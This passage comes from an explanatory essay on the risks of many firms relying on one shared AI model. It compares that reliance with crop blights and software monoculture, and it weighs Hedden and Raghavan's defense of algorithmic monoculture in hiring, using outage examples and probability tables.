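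However, a single system is easier to investigate, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues. If every employer uses one algorithm, hiring outcomes follow directly from its ranking, which may make discrimination easier to find and correct. With many algorithms, the outcomes depend on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

Investigators can also run a model on thousands of test cases without waiting for plants to grow. But they need access to the model and a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The pymetrics study lacked a reliable way to check whether the rejections were correct.

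### What remains to fall back on

After the 1970 blight, seed companies still had resistant inbreds only because they needed their pollen to maintain the sterile lines. An employer that replaces its recruiters with an AI system has no similar routine need for them, and few of its staff may remember how to recruit after a few years.

A company can store an earlier model cheaply and copy it as often as it likes, whereas seed companies needed several growing seasons to multiply their seed. Many companies also have practice restoring old systems. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* argues that the Internet has survived years of break-ins because companies are better at recovering from disasters than at preventing them. But an earlier model may have the same fault as the current one, especially if its developers used the same training data. The company then needs a different model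 or people who can do the work, and old skills are much harder to keep than old software.

The CrowdStrike failure gives some idea of what happens when neither is ready. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines lost its system for tracking pilot and cabin crew assignments, and that emergency phone lines failed in several US states. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, although nothing had happened to their planes or crews. Prospect compares the outage with the corn blight, but incorrectly says that 70 percent of farms had grown the same variety of corn, when they had grown many hybrids with the same cytoplasm.

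After the 1970 blight, seed companies could hire teenagers to pull tassels again. Training a new loan officer or radiologist takes much longer, so if people lose these skills, a failure of shared AI could be harder to recover from than the corn blight. The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 lasted a few hours at most, too short to test how well companies would manage without them for a month.

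### Whether the survivors can make up the loss

Schneier also questions the value of having some survivors. A lobster lays thousands of eggs and ignores them, and about two in every 50,000 grow to legal size. A bird lays a few eggs and works hard to keep most of the chicks alive. Schneier thinks computer networks are more like birds, so protecting the existing machines matters even more than making them different from one another.

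In the comments on *Software Monoculture*, Schneier's blog copy of the essay, a reader named Bruce Clement wrote that the Irish "cared about potatoes in bulk", while most Internet users care about their own computer. Correlation between failures does not change the chance that any one computer fails, so someone who cares only about their own gains nothing if other people's fail on different days. A farmer does gain when plants don't all fail together, because the surviving plants still produce food.

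This objection is sound for one person and one decision. A correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't compensate another for a wrong one. But a person who applies to ten employers has ten chances, and those chances lose most of their value if the employers all make the same mistake. People also rely on systems they don't own. An ambulance can go to another hospital if one hospital's computers fail, but not if every hospital in the city has the same problem.

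What survives a failure limits the damage only if it can replace what was lost. A bushel of Minnesota corn could replace a bushel lost in Georgia. In the July 2024 CrowdStrike failure, more than 99 percent of Windows machines kept working, but a home computer could not take over crew scheduling for Delta. Prospect reports that almost 60 percent of Fortune 500 companies used CrowdStrike, which helps explain why a failure on so few machines caused so much disruption. The failure of a shared AI model used for a few essential services could do more harm than the loss of the same proportion of a crop.

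### What variety costs

Several critics objected more to the proposed remedy, diversifying software, than to the claim that uniformity is risky. In a mailing-list message, Ranum (2005) called the concept of software monoculture "ridiculous" and said that the many versions of Linux showed how fast administration costs rise when systems vary. Gunderloy asked whether a company's staff could secure eight web servers and five databases better than one of each. Dave Aucsmith, who replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), used an airline as an example. It standardizes its aircraft to save on buying, operating and maintaining them, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one.

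Variety can even make a network less secure, because an attacker can choose the weakest part. Suppose each of two operating systems has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious breach in a year. A company that uses only one has a 10 percent chance of a breach that puts every computer at risk. If it puts half its computers on each system, the chance of at least one breach rises to 19 percent, while the chance that attackers breach both falls to 1 percent. Splitting the computers therefore nearly doubles the chance that all of them are at risk if an intruder can easily move between the halves, but cuts it by 90 percent if a strong barrier separates them.

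A 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's plan for a standard desktop computer considered the same trade-off. Its report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008), recommended going ahead with the plan. Participants believed that most successful attacks exploited mistakes in how computers were set up, and that experts could get a single configuration right. They had no data to confirm this. They also expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the software itself, which uniformity makes more dangerous.

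The report therefore recommended random changes to the hidden details of each copy, much as Forrest and colleagues had proposed in 1997. Such changes keep the administrative savings but often turn an intrusion into a crash, which doesn't help much if the system has to stay on. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), the same two computer scientists called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

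Most of these arguments concern variety within one organization. An airline can standardize on one aircraft while other airlines choose different ones, and a farmer can plant a single variety while the neighbors plant others. The networking specialist Scott Bradner thought such differences between organizations would not help much with desktop computers, because it would be nearly impossible to find more than three operating systems. He called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant" (Bradner, 2004). Buyers of AI models have more suppliers, but models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

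The alternatives to a shared model may also be worse. Suppose a million qualified people each apply to five employers. In one case, the employers share a model that wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified applicants. In the other, each employer has its own weaker model that wrongly rejects 8 percent, with errors independent of the other models' errors.

| | Wrong rejections | People wrongly rejected by all five |
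|---|---|---|
| One better model | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Five weaker models | 400,000 | About 3 |

The weaker models make 60 percent more mistakes but leave almost nobody without an offer. Real models' errors overlap, so the actual benefit would be smaller. If each person needed only one decision, such as a medical diagnosis, the better shared model would harm fewer people.

### Hedden and Raghavan's defense of monoculture

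Hedden and Raghavan warn against using "a quick analogy with agriculture" to reject algorithmic monoculture. They consider three objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring: that it excludes people, affects their ability to improve their prospects, and wastes information.

Their answer on exclusion relies on the number of jobs being fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next available candidate on its list. With three candidates, two firms and every ranking equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share an algorithm or use separate ones.

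Blight can ruin 5 percent of fields in one year and 80 percent in another. But in hiring, if the number of jobs is fixed, the share of candidates left out does not vary. A shared algorithm can change only which candidates are left out.

The premise is reasonable for many jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans and college places. It fails where a correct decision for one person doesn't take a place that someone else could have had. If every clinic's software misses the same kind of tumor, more patients go untreated. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that medicine and criminal justice differ in structure, and leave them to later research.

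Hedden and Raghavan also model firms that hire directly from an algorithm's ranking, and set aside the earlier stage in which software decides whose application a recruiter will read. They think getting past that stage often does little for someone who doesn't get the job. The pymetrics records come from that earlier stage. Their argument suggests that another applicant may have gained from each rejection, but it doesn't show that the right people were rejected.

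Whether sharing an algorithm is worse for a disadvantaged group depends on which algorithms are available. If each one ranks some group at the bottom, employers who share one will give that group no jobs, while a mix of algorithms might leave every group with some. If none is that biased, every group gets some jobs when employers share an algorithm, but a mix could still leave one group with none by chance. Hedden and Raghavan do not think either assumption is obviously more realistic, so settling this part of the dispute requires evidence about actual algorithms.

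Hedden and Raghavan find the arguments about agency equally mixed. One worry is that rejected applicants can't improve their chances if the next employer receives the same score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to education and other things people can change. But pymetrics did reuse applicants' results, so the worry is not just theoretical. Their stronger reply is that the extra chances variety offers go mainly to people who have the means to send more applications.

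The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game. Averaging the scores of several algorithms would make gaming any one of them less worthwhile. But people facing many algorithms could also pick one firm and game its test.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of information. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates with imperfect estimates of each candidate's ability. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality. Firms that all used the average of the separate estimates did best. A monoculture can therefore outperform variety if it combines many algorithms, although someone has to pay to develop them all.

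They add that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. They cite a proof that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half of the best possible total result. This depends on firms being able to find useful independent information. Seed companies were also free to use normal cytoplasm, but had no commercial reason to while the weakness of T-cytoplasm was hidden.

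Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop exploring. If the better of two options happens to do badly at first, and everyone sees the same results and chooses whatever looks best, nobody may try it again. Groups with separate records are less likely to all give up on it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to misidentify the better option. Companies such as Google and Netflix reduce this problem by deliberately showing people some less promising results.

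Pioneer's unconverted hybrid, 3369A, was a case of useful variety in corn that nobody had planned as an experiment.

Hedden and Raghavan show that algorithmic monoculture isn't always harmful, but none of their three objections concerns a sudden failure of the shared system. An average of several models resembles a wheat plant with several resistance genes. But if every firm gets that average from one supplier, an outage or a bad update stops them all. Crop epidemics vary considerably, but they are a better guide to that danger than to fairness in hiring.

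| | Corn | Potato | Banana | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New race of a fungus | Disease new to Europe | Soil fungus, later a separate lineage | Built-in error, attack or bad update |
| Speed of damage | Months | Months | Decades | Minutes for a bad update |
| Visible signs | Dying plants | Rotting plants and tubers | Wilting plants, often after a delay | Clear in an outage, but a shared misjudgment can look like agreement |
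| Fallback | Same hybrids with normal cytoplasm | No resistant potato, and too little other food the poor could afford | Cavendish for Gros Michel, but no export replacement for Cavendish yet | Other models, or people who can still do the work |
| Time to replace | Under two years | More than 30 years for a partly resistant variety | About 75 years for Gros Michel | Hours for a stored version, longer if the training data is at fault |
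| Could survivors make up the loss? | Largely, with grain reserves | No | For a time, by using new land | Only if they can do the same work |
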